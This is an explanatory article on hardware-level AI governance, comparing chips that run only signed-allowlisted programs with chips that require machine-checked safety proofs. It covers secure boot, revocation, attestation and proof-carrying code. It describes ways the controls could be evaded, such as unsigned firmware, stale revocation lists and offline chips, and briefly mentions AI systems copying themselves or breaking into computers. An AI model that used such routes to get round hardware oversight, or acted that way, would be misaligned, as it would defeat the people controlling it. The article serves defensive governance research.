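# Signed Allowlists and Machine-Checked Proofs as Conditions for Running Programs on AI Chips

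## Two conditions a chip can set before it runs a program

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs large neural networks. Like an ordinary computer, it will run almost any program its user loads. Some researchers want the chip itself to check each program before running it, and to refuse any that doesn't meet a condition. The condition can take two forms. Under a signed allowlist, the chip runs a program only if an approving authority, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, has signed it. Under a proof requirement, the chip runs a program from anyone, provided it comes with a formal proof that the program meets a published specification.

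A signed allowlist lets one organisation decide which programs a chip may run. A proof requirement replaces that organisation's judgement with a mathematical test, although somebody still has to write the specification that programs must meet.

### Russell's testimony and Yang's essay

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished type-A machines, which run anything not known to be malicious, from type-B machines, which run only programs known to be safe (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). A computer with a virus scanner is type A. The scanner compares each program with a list of known threats, so it misses a new threat that nobody has listed yet. A type-B machine doesn't run a new program until someone shows that it is safe.

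Russell was concerned about people who would deliberately deploy dangerous AI and ignore any law against it. He thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. High-end chips are easier to police because very few companies make them, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. A check inside the chip would therefore apply even to users whom no regulator could find.

Russell proposed introducing the check in two stages. At first, the chip would check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised software producer, as many web browsers already do. Later, each program would come with its own proof of safety, which the hardware could check efficiently. Russell called the proof-based check the most robust and general solution because it does away with "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". He credited the technique to the computer scientist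 George Necula, whose proof-carrying code dates from the 1990s, and conceded that few had adopted it. He said the switch would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users, and suggested that software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions of their products that run only on type-B machines.

This plan has a gap. In the same testimony, Russell told the senators that nobody knew how to write down a criterion that would exclude just those AI systems that threaten human existence. Signing could begin without one, since an authority can approve programs on whatever grounds it likes, but proofs could not. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell accepted that "safe" is too general a property to define and proposed ruling out particular conduct by an AI system instead, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, or advising terrorists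 on biological weapons. This helps more with some kinds of conduct than others. An engineer can write a precise rule about which network addresses a program may contact, but whether a paragraph of text amounts to advice on a weapon depends on its meaning, which is much harder to express in a formal language.

Edward Yang drew the same contrast eleven years before the hearing in *How to build DRM you can trust* (2012), an essay about digital rights management, the technology publishers use to limit what buyers can do with films, games and software. Yang wrote that a processor requiring signatures permits only the programs a corporation has signed with its private key, while one that checks proofs permits the corporation's programs and any others that a user or volunteer can write and prove to satisfy the public theorems built into the hardware. But he worried that a firm might fit the theorems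 so closely to its own code that nobody else's could pass.

One reader, Andrew Martin, objected that Yang had misdescribed the existing technology, because the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, deliberately wrote its specifications to avoid a regime in which only one corporation's code can run. His correction to Yang's history is fair, but a signed allowlist is still a closed scheme by definition.

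Yang also pointed out that general-purpose computers are everywhere, so a processor that refuses programs achieves nothing unless it offers something other machines lack. He was thinking of 3D printers and machines that synthesise biological material. An AI chip offers a great volume of computation. A user can still run a refused program on a laptop, but cannot train a frontier model there. The restriction is worth considering only because, as Russell noted, there are few manufacturers.

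### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A signature scheme starts with a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The authority can therefore sign the fingerprint instead of the whole program.

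To sign programs, the authority needs two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. The following example uses RSA, one of the older schemes, with toy numbers and without the safeguards that real versions add. The public key is the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. Suppose a program's hash is 4. The authority computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip receives the program and the signature, computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the hash the chip has computed from the program, so the program may run. If someone tampers with the program and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the chip does not run the program.

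Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the private exponent. Real RSA keys use a modulus of several hundred digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a practical time on today's computers.

The signature check gives no protection if an attacker can replace the public key in the chip with their own. The chip therefore needs a root of trust, a part (usually fixed code and keys) that every later check assumes is correct. Engineers typically place it in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. A proof requirement also needs a root of trust, so that nobody can replace the checker or the specification. Yang left the trustworthiness of the hardware out of his essay, calling it "a deep and thorny issue", and it is equally difficult for both conditions.

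### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A formal specification is a precise statement, in a mathematical language, of what a program must or must not do. Yang's warm-up example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state in English and one line in Coq, a language for machine-checked proofs. Even that statement requires definitions of integers and exponentiation. Programs are harder to specify. In Yang's example of car software, "steering works properly" is hopeless as a formal statement, but a partial version is practical, such as requiring the right mechanical output within a set number of milliseconds of an input from the wheel.

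A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Under one such rule, Q follows from P and "P implies Q". A proof checker is a program or circuit that takes a theorem and a proof, tests every step, and returns yes or no.

Take a specification that allows a program to write only to memory cells 0 to 99. The program accepts a whole number, divides it by 100 and writes to the cell whose number is the remainder. Its proof runs roughly as follows:

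1. The remainder of a whole number divided by 100 is at least 0 and at most 99.
2. Every write in this program goes to a cell numbered by such a remainder.
3. Every write therefore goes to a cell between 0 and 99.

If a checker accepts these steps, the program meets its specification for every possible input, which no test could establish. The program may still fill those hundred cells with nonsense, because the specification does not cover what it writes there.

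Whoever supplies the program does almost all the work. A machine-checked proof must include every step, even those mathematicians leave out because their readers can fill them in. Yang estimated that a three-line human proof about Euclid's algorithm might grow to a page. Large programs can have too much code for a verification project to handle. The chip only has to check the proof, not find it. Once it has accepted the proof, it can discard it and run the program directly.

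### What a chip learns from each check

Let c be the program, pk the authority's public key, s a signature, Spec the specification and p a proof. The two rules are then:

- **Signed allowlist:** the chip admits c if Verify(pk, H(c), s) is true for a supplied signature s.
- **Proof requirement:** the chip admits c if Check(Spec, c, p) is true for a supplied proof p.

In the toy example, a valid signature exists for the tampered program too. It is the number 14, since 14³ = 2,744 leaves the remainder 5 on division by 33. Only the secrecy of the private exponent stops an attacker from calculating it. With proofs, if the checker and its logic are sound, no valid proof exists for a program that violates the specification, so there is no secret whose theft would produce one. Simon Farnsworth pointed out in a comment on Yang's essay that a signing scheme is broken once users know enough to approve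 programs themselves, while users of a proof scheme can be given everything they need to do so.

A valid signature shows the chip that somebody used the private key to sign a file with the program's hash. Any confidence about the program's behaviour has to come from the authority's review before signing, which the chip cannot check. The essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* considers an AI agent that receives a new skill from a third party. A signature helps confirm where the skill came from, but many supply-chain attacks remain possible.

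A proof that the chip accepts establishes that the program has the specified property if the checker is correct and the hardware behaves as its mathematical description assumes. The property is only as useful as the specification that defines it. The proof does not establish who wrote the program or why.

Neither formula specifies how much c includes. The same code can run a harmless neural network or a dangerous one, depending on the weights, which are the billions of learned numbers that the user loads as data. A signature on the code alone does not cover the weights or the settings, and a proof about memory cells does not show what the network will write in reply to a question.

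Permission for a program also differs from a licence for a chip, which lets the chip operate for a set time or amount of computation, whatever program it runs.

Either condition can fail in two ways. A wrong admission is when the chip runs a program that the rule was meant to keep out, for example because the authority missed a hidden fault or the specification failed to exclude it. A wrong refusal is when the chip rejects a program that the rule was meant to allow, perhaps because the authority has not yet reviewed it, or because its programmers cannot prove that it meets the specification even though it does. Type-B machines are meant to reduce wrong admissions, but they cause more wrong refusals as a result.

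People will disagree about which refusals are wrong. Russell's testimony described the internal workings of large language models as unknown, so a chip that required proof of how a model will behave would probably block every large language model in use. A company that sells these models would consider this a catastrophic error. Russell answered in a later talk that the companies had chosen a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements, and that the problem was theirs. A weaker specification, limited to memory or network access, would allow the models to run but guarantee less about their behavior.

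### Proposals as of October 2026

For customers' AI workloads (the programs they submit, with their settings and data), both conditions appear to exist only as proposals. No known AI chip on sale, law in force or treaty draft imposes either one, though drafts circulate quickly in this field.

In an interview for Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell said his best bet for preventing unsafe AI was still a chip that checks whether software is safe to run, and that he expected it to be a challenge. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (Stellar Moments, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. It is a summary of a January 2026 webinar of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, and it reports that he had consulted hardware architects, security experts and specialists in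 formal proof and found them "reasonably optimistic". The summary names none of them and gives neither a design nor a cost, so it is weak evidence that such a chip can be built.

Other papers propose related designs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) imagines data-centre chips that would run an AI program only with a certificate of safety. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor to each AI chip, which would verify claims about the chip's use and could also enforce them.

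The nearest thing to a signed allowlist for AI is a suggestion from Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley. In early October 2026, he and other researchers, more than two dozen in all, published a working paper on a ten-year pause in training new frontier models. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and would make inference-only chips, which run existing ones. Holliday told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that as an option within this plan, makers could set up the inference-only chips to run only approved models.

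Lawmakers have so far proposed a different power. Collins (2026), in *Powerful AI systems can go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways*, reported on a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI models that advance too quickly. A shutdown order stops a model after someone has judged it dangerous, but the machine remains type-A. Some research on proofs, such as *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), also takes a different approach, attaching machine-checkable proofs to an AI system's answers rather than to the programs a chip receives.

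## How a chip enforces a list of signed programs

Phones already enforce lists of this kind. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mechanisms in the iPhone's chip stop the owner from installing unauthorised applications. An AI chip could restrict workloads in the same way, but a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, and the resulting model depends heavily on the training data.

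### From submission to execution

Take a company that wants to train a model on chips with a signed allowlist. Its program goes through five steps:

1. The company sends the approving authority its source code, its settings and instructions for building the program.
2. The authority's reviewers read and test the code, then decide, sometimes wrongly, whether to approve it.
3. The company and the authority each build the program from the same source and check that they get the same file.
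4. The authority signs the file's hash with its private key.
5. The chip receives the program and the signature, computes the hash itself and verifies the signature with the authority's public key. If the check succeeds, the program starts.

The company and the authority build the program separately because reviewers read source code, whereas a chip runs the bytes that a compiler makes from it. Two people who compile the same source often get different bytes, since a compiler may insert the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these variations, so everyone who uses the same compiler version and settings gets an identical file. The authority then knows that the file it signs comes from the code its reviewers read. Without this step, a company could submit harmless source code with a file built from different code. Both sides still depend on the compiler, which could put the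 same fault into both copies.

Before computing the hash, the chip must also copy the program file into memory that the user cannot change. Otherwise, a user could pass the check with an approved file and swap in another before the program starts.

In an AI job, a control program usually runs on an ordinary processor, the CPU, and sends the AI chip small routines called kernels, some of which the software generates while the job is running. If only the AI chip checks signatures, it checks only kernels, many of which just multiply tables of numbers, whichever model is running. If the CPU checks the control program, the CPU needs as much protection as the AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes protected start-up on both kinds of processor.

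### The chain from boot code to workload

A signature check on workloads is only as reliable as the software that performs it, so the chip has to check that software too. When the chip powers on, it runs boot code, which is part of its root of trust. The boot code verifies the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The firmware verifies the operating system or driver, which verifies the workload. The public key for the first check is also part of the root of trust and is stored in read-only memory or in fuses, tiny connections that the factory burns to record bits permanently. The key for workloads can be stored there too, or in firmware that the boot code has already verified.

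Building these parts into hardware protects them from attackers but also prevents repairs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that if cryptographers abandon a signature method built into a chip, the owner has to replace the hardware.

A chip can enforce the list only if every step of its startup process verifies the next piece of software before running it. If the boot code loads firmware without verifying it, an attacker can install firmware that accepts every signature as valid. The chip will then run any program, even though the authority's private key is still secret and its signatures are still sound. Later checks cannot fix this, because the attacker's firmware controls the data they receive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that inspectors must usually verify a computer system from the ground up.

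Engineers call the lower part of this chain secure boot. According to Baker and colleagues, it aims to guarantee that a chip runs only approved system software, meaning the firmware and operating system. A signed allowlist extends the chain from the system software to the user's program. The hardware vendor normally approves the system software, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to pass that role to an international inspector by revoking the vendor's keys.

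Secure boot often includes an option to turn it off. A firmware update could remove that option, but vendors who tried this left flaws that attackers could exploit. Baker and colleagues also suggest a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The counter would not prevent anyone from bypassing the check, but an inspector could read it to learn that someone had.

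In a cluster, the chain must also cover the other chips each chip works with. Otherwise, a user could connect chips that enforce the rules to chips that do not, or use a tampered CPU to send unrecorded instructions to an intact AI chip. One remedy is for each chip to require a signed certificate from the others before working with them.

### What an entry on the list can name

The amount of reviewing depends on what the authority signs. Suppose the company wants to try all 200 combinations of ten learning rates (how far each training step adjusts the model), five batch sizes (how many examples each step uses) and four model sizes.

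**An exact binary.** If the settings are part of the program file, the authority has to sign 200 files. It knows exactly what the chips may run, and reviewers can save time by comparing each file with the last. But a one-line correction to the shared code changes all 200 hashes, and the company must reapply for each one.

The authority can sign a template, which is one program together with a list of permitted settings. The chip checks the user's settings against the list before running the program. The company needs only one signature, but the reviewers have to consider every permitted combination, including those the company never intends to use. If the authority allows a continuous range of values instead of a list, there are too many combinations to test individually. The chip also needs extra code to read the settings correctly.

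In the **trusted publisher** model, the authority signs the company's public key, and the company signs its programs. The chip verifies both signatures. The authority reviews the company once and does not need to see the 200 files. Russell's plan to begin with signatures from authorised software producers fits this model. The trusted publisher model takes the least work to run, but it is also the least informative, because the authority's approval shows only that it trusted the publisher. The model also creates another private key that thieves could steal.

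An authority could mix the three, for example by trusting publishers for small jobs and requiring exact binaries for the largest training runs.

### Programs that run other programs

A signature on code does not cover the data the code reads. This matters most for an interpreter, whose input is itself a program. The Python interpreter, for example, reads instructions from a file and carries them out. An authority that signs a general interpreter has in effect approved every script that anyone gives it.

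The authority can require the interpreter to verify a signature on each script, which adds another check to the chain. It can also sign the data along with the program. That could work for a fixed set of training data, but nobody can sign users' questions to a chatbot in advance.

### Withdrawing approval

A program's signature remains valid even if the authority changes its mind about the program. If an approved program turns out to be dangerous, the authority cannot recall the copies, so it needs a way to make chips reject them.

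The authority can publish a revocation list, which is a signed list of hashes or publishers' keys that chips must refuse. A user can keep running a revoked program by disconnecting the chip so that it never receives the list, or by supplying an old list that still carries a genuine signature. To block old lists, the authority numbers each one, and the chip stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower number. To stop users from escaping by disconnecting, the chip has to refuse all work once its list is too old. A chip in an isolated facility then needs regular deliveries of new lists, by hand if necessary.

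An authority can end its approval of a program without sending the chip a later message if it signs an expiry date along with the program's hash. The chip refuses to run the program after that date. An offline chip can enforce this only if it has a clock that keeps running without mains power and that the user cannot set back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence for chips that expires after a set amount of computation, which requires a secure meter instead of a clock. An authority could limit its approval of a program in the same way.

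Expiry can be slow to stop a faulty program, however. If an approval lasts 90 days and the authority discovers a fault on day 10, an offline chip can run the program for another 80 days. Shorter approvals reduce the delay but require more renewals, and a user might try to collect renewals in advance. For chip licences, Harack and colleagues suggest that the authority send a fresh random string with each renewal and require the chip to encrypt the string with its own private key, which would make early requests infeasible. A late request could prompt an inspection, but AI chips break down often enough that a missed renewal alone is weak evidence of misuse.

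A version counter prevents a chip from running old versions of programs that the authority has since corrected. Each version has a number, and the counter stores the lowest number the chip will accept. The counter can only go up, for instance because the chip burns a fuse at each increase. Once the counter is at 7, versions 1 to 6 will not run, even if the chip is offline and their signatures are genuine. But a chip that has never received the instruction to move from 6 to 7 will still run version 6.

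CNAS proposes a security module that would block an AI chip unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date, which would force owners to install fixes. A disconnected chip cannot detect that a newer version exists, so the rule needs an expiry date or regular contact with the authority. The authority cannot withdraw approval during any period of offline use it permits.

If the chip checks a program only when it loads, a later revocation does not stop a run already under way. Training runs can last for months, so the chip has to repeat the check at intervals for a revocation to take effect during a run.

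### What Nvidia's H100 already checks

The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, already has the lower levels of the chain of trust. Ansari cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes how Nvidia fuses keys onto the chip during manufacture and how a secure boot process verifies the firmware's signature.

The H100 also supports attestation, which lets someone else check what software a chip has loaded. In the general procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device takes measurements, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs them with its own private key. The person checking uses a matching public key, shared in advance, to verify the signature, and then compares the measurements with the expected values. For the H100, an isolated area of the CPU called a trusted execution environment verifies the signed measurements. A customer who finds the wrong firmware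 can decline to send any data, but attestation does not by itself stop a program from running.

Nvidia signs its own firmware, but customers can write and run kernels without its approval. To enforce a signed allowlist, Nvidia would have to add a signature check where workloads load, and somebody would have to review the workloads. The review could be harder than adding the check, because one company controls the firmware while many customers write programs.

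Nvidia's protections serve cloud customers who share machines or do not trust the operator, whereas an allowlist has to work against the machine's owner, who can open the case. The RAND report found that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Harack and colleagues also note that Nvidia did not intend its confidential computing, which keeps data and code hidden while a chip works on them, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

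Ansari also names scale as a limit, because confidential computing on these chips did not cover several GPUs working together. This may not hold for newer chips, since the source is from 2024 and Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would add the feature.

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build the hardware security its module requires. Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use. These estimates don't include the time needed to set up an organisation that can review customers' programs.

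### Proposals for approving AI workloads

Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign certificates describing the work they have done. The user would declare whether a workload trains a model or runs one, and where its weights and data are in memory. Approved system software would compare the declaration with the code and data, and the chip would sign the result. An inspector could then test whether the model, code and data followed the rules. A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software. Checking the declarations is an unsolved problem, because a user can disguise a model's weights as harmless output. Users might also hide certificates, so the chip would keep a secure count of those it produced.

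Under an allowlist, the authority signs a program before it runs, whereas here the chip signs a record of what it ran. Baker and colleagues bring the two approaches closer with "compliance-locked" chips. In one design, a chip slows itself down unless an inspector periodically confirms from the chip's certificates that it is following the rules. A forbidden program could still run until the next confirmation was due. A more ambitious design would check each workload automatically on the chip. Either design would give the inspector power over the owner's computers, and the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. It also describes a milder arrangement in which the owner's state issues the licences and the inspector watches but has no veto.

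Rival states are unlikely to accept a list that only one of them controls. Harack and colleagues propose that the states inspect hardware and code together, then use attestation to confirm that a data centre is running the agreed code. The researchers believe existing technology makes this possible, though engineers would have to rebuild much of the hardware and software so that both sides could examine them. The proposal mainly covers the software that monitors compliance, so the two states could agree on that software without approving every workload.

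The same paper comes closest to describing a signed allowlist in an appendix on licences for individual training runs. A developer would submit a training plan containing the code, data and settings. The licensing authority could have the plan evaluated, with its contents kept confidential, then issue a licence valid only with that plan. If the developer later used different data or settings, the hardware would either stop the run or leave evidence for an inspector.

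Such a licence covers the data as well as the code, but it requires much more from the hardware. The chips would have to compare the training run with the plan and allow for the digital errors that inevitably occur across tens of thousands of chips. Harack and colleagues regard ordinary chip licences as relatively workable but call this mechanism speculative. They also describe a similar licence for running a finished model. It would cover the model's code and settings, but not users' questions, which would arrive later as unsigned data.

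Ansari reviews other proposals that would divide the power to approve a training run. The run would start only when all the required parties had signed, much as some nuclear launch procedures require two people to act. In one version, a majority of a chosen group of governments could approve a run, and a threshold signature could enforce this rule. No prototype exists. Designers have yet to work out who would sign, how to manage the keys, what happens if a signatory does not reply, and how much delay the process would add.

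Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. A signed allowlist for customers' programs is not among them, but several rely on similar technology:

| Mechanism | Rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing with remote attestation, built on existing commercial features | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Licensing with remote attestation, secure against states with physical access to the chips | Requires R&D | Technically plausible, but no working prototype |
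| Attestation of workloads in trusted execution environments | Requires R&D | As above |
| Compute licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | As above |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a working system |

None of the five reaches the top rating, "currently deployable". Ansari based the ratings on published literature, so unpublished work at chip companies could be further along. Ansari also took the more conservative view where sources disagreed.

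## How a chip checks a proof that comes with a program

The proof check that Russell proposed builds on work by George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted an operating system to run untrusted code inside its own protected memory, where one stray write can crash the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called their method proof-carrying code because the proof comes with the program.

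### From the safety policy to the proof

The recipient starts by publishing a safety policy, a specification that a machine can apply to programs. Necula and Lee's policies have three parts. The first is a precondition, which lists what the recipient guarantees when it starts the program, for example that a certain register (a storage slot inside the processor) holds the address of a buffer. The second is a set of logical rules that determine which steps a proof may use. The third is a generator, which reads a program and produces a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program cannot break the policy.

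To design the generator, Necula and Lee imagined a version of the processor that checks every memory access beforehand and stops if the policy forbids it. A program is safe if this imaginary machine never stops it in this way. The real processor makes no such checks, but a program that would pass all of them behaves the same way on both machines, so the real processor doesn't need them.

The generator works backwards from the last instruction. For each instruction, it works out what must be true just before that instruction runs:

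| Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| Return | Whatever the policy requires at the end, which may be nothing |
| Write to address a | The policy allows writes to a, and the condition for the rest of the program holds after the write |
| Set register r to x + y | The condition for the rest of the program, with x + y in place of r |
| Jump if x = 0 | If x = 0, the condition at the place jumped to; otherwise, the condition for the next instruction |

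At the first instruction, the generator has a condition VC₀ that covers every path through the program. With Pre for the precondition, the verification condition is:

For all register values and memory contents, Pre implies VC₀.

The producer has to prove this formula, usually with the help of a theorem prover, because the generator does not decide whether it is true. The producer then sends the program and the proof together. The recipient runs its own generator on the program and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. Necula stressed in *Proof-Carrying Code* that both sides compute the formula. If the recipient took it from the producer, a dishonest producer could send a true formula unrelated to the program, such as "1 + 1 = 2", with a valid proof.

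A policy can set finer limits than a fixed range of addresses. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating system keeps a table in which each user has a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. Their test program adds one to the data word in seven instructions. Its proof must show, among other things, that r + 8 − 8 = r. Registers on that processor wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so the logical rule for this step applies only if r fits in a register, which the precondition guarantees. The checker took 1.4 milliseconds to accept the proof.

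### A loop that writes past its buffer

Suppose a chip's policy lets a program write only to a buffer called out, which has len cells numbered 0 to len − 1. The precondition is that n is a whole number from 0 to len. The first program fills n cells one at a time:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    out[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The generator cannot work backwards through a loop when it does not know how often the loop will run. The producer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here 0 ≤ i is enough, since n and len never change. The verification condition then has three parts:

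1. The invariant holds at the start, because i is 0.
2. Every write is allowed: if 0 ≤ i, i < n and n ≤ len, then 0 ≤ i ≤ len − 1.
3. Each pass preserves the invariant: if 0 ≤ i, then 0 ≤ i + 1.

Only the second part takes any work. Since i and n are whole numbers, i < n means i ≤ n − 1. Since n ≤ len, n − 1 ≤ len − 1. Therefore i ≤ len − 1, and every write lands inside the buffer. The proof covers every permitted n and len, so the chip does not need a new one when the user changes the size of the job. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes an early prototype for Linux. Its checker handles loops in the same three parts, and the producer's software searches for the invariants.

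A programmer now speeds up the loop by writing four cells in each pass:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    out[i] = 0
    out[i+1] = 0
    out[i+2] = 0
    out[i+3] = 0
    i = i + 4
```

The last write in each pass goes to cell i + 3, so the producer must prove that i + 3 ≤ len − 1. The known facts still give only i ≤ len − 1, and no valid proof exists because the condition can be false. For example, if n = len = 10, the passes start at i = 0, 4 and 8. The third pass runs because 8 is less than 10, and it writes to cells 8, 9, 10 and 11, but the buffer ends at cell 9. A sound checker will reject any supposed proof for this program.

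Now suppose the precondition also guarantees that n is a multiple of 4. The producer adds "i is a multiple of 4" to the invariant. This condition is true at the start and stays true because each pass adds 4 to i. If i < n and both are multiples of 4, they differ by at least 4, so i + 4 ≤ n ≤ len. Subtracting 1 gives i + 3 ≤ len − 1, which completes the proof.

Spare cells at the end of the buffer would also make the program safe, since a buffer of 12 cells is large enough for n = 10. If the chip can guarantee neither, the producer can change the program so that the fast loop runs only while i + 3 < n and the slow loop fills the remaining cells. With n = 10, the fast loop fills cells 0 to 7 and the slow loop fills 8 and 9. Necula and Lee noted that a producer who cannot complete a proof can add tests to the program, which slows it somewhat.

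A signature check would accept either version of the loop once the authority had signed it. A reviewer who tested the fast version with n = 8, 64 or 1,024 would see nothing wrong. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in a GPU kernel that reads eight numbers at a time. Load k is safe only if 8k + 7 is less than the length of the array, and nothing in the kernel ensured this. Given an array of one number, the first load read seven numbers past the end. Most ordinary checking tools would miss the error if those seven numbers lay inside a larger block of memory that the program was allowed to use.

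### Altered code and altered proofs

Suppose an attacker intercepts the slow program and its proof, then replaces the slow loop with the fast one. The chip runs its generator on the code that arrives and obtains the condition i + 3 ≤ len − 1. The old proof establishes only i ≤ len − 1, so the chip refuses the program. If the attacker changes the proof instead, either a step breaks a logical rule or the conclusion differs from the one the chip requires.

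Some alterations pass the check. If the attacker makes the slow program write 7 instead of 0, the verification condition stays the same because it doesn't include the value written. The old proof is still valid, so the chip runs the altered program. An attacker could also substitute an unrelated program that has its own valid proof. In both cases the code that runs still obeys the policy, which is why Necula and Lee described tampering as "either detected or harmless".

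An altered program that still passes the proof check is harmless only to the recipient, and only in the ways the policy covers. If the alteration makes a company's training program write sevens instead of the correct values, the company loses its work. To detect the alteration, the company needs its own hash or signature, even on a chip that admits programs by proof alone.

### The packet-filter experiment of 1996

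Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. A filter runs inside the operating system for every packet, so it has to be safe and fast. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filter also had to leave certain registers alone and jump only forwards. Banning backward jumps rules out loops, so every filter was certain to finish.

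They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, which gives no protection against memory errors. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
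| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof, at least two thousand times as long as the checker took to verify it. The prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a missing fact about arithmetic.

They measured the filters' speed on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The standard method at the time, an interpreter that tested each memory access as the filter ran, was about ten times slower. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts tests into the machine code. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a programming language that prevents memory errors. *Preliminary Results*, a report on a separate prototype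 for Intel-type processors, gives a similar tenfold gain over the interpreter.

Checking the proof delayed the start, but the filters then ran faster and made up the lost time. Counting the delay, the TCP filter overtook the interpreter after 1,200 packets, Modula-3 after 10,500 and software fault isolation after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took about half a minute.

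Necula and Lee had no complete signature scheme to compare with proofs. They expected that signatures from a good scheme would be faster to check and much faster to produce, because signing doesn't require searching for a proof.

The largest filter had 47 instructions, and none had a loop. Necula and Lee also proved one looping program safe, a 39-instruction routine that detects errors in packet headers. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and the checker accepted its proof in 3.6 milliseconds. They had to write the loop invariant by hand, and they considered invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. They also warned that a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program, although none of theirs did. The software that trains a large model is far longer and runs on many processors at once, so these times are a poor basis for estimating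 how long it would take to check a proof for an AI workload.

Evidence from a recent proposal for Linux shows that checking can stay fast for long proofs. Linux lets users load small programs called eBPF programs, descendants of the packet filters, and its built-in verifier determines whether each is safe without being given a proof. The verifier rejects some safe programs because its analysis is too imprecise. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed that in such cases the verifier should request a proof of the missing fact from software outside the core of the operating system, then check that proof. With this change, Linux could accept 403 of 512 programs it had rejected. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes, thousands of times the size of Necula and Lee's, and the checker took about three seconds at most. These programs, too, run on ordinary processors.

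### Provable contracts and GPUs

Necula and Lee were protecting an operating system from its users' code. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extend the method to machines that could harm people. They use the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that the action complies with a formal specification. Provably compliant hardware is any device that operates under such a contract. Their examples include drones, DNA synthesisers and GPUs (most AI chips are GPUs). A compliant GPU could run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's specification.

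They do not give a chip design, but the checker could run on a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Like the IFP proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor beside the AI chip. This guarantee processor would have access to everything going to and from the AI chip and could run a proof checker as one of its programs.

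If someone tried to break into the enclosure, the device would erase its private keys so that nobody could use them to sign false claims about the chip. Erasing the keys would not be enough for a proof requirement, because checking a proof uses no secret, and an owner who cut out the checker might still have a working AI chip. A proof requirement would probably need a harsher option that the FlexHEG paper also describes, in which the device burns fuses on the AI chip so that it never runs again.

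Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, but a checker only has to read one string from start to finish. They expect AI to do the searching, partly by splitting proofs into smaller ones. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are about a trillion possible strings of 40 symbols, but searching for two halves of 20 symbols separately leaves only about two million candidates. The check can be reliable even if the AI that found the proof is not, as long as that AI did not also write the checker.

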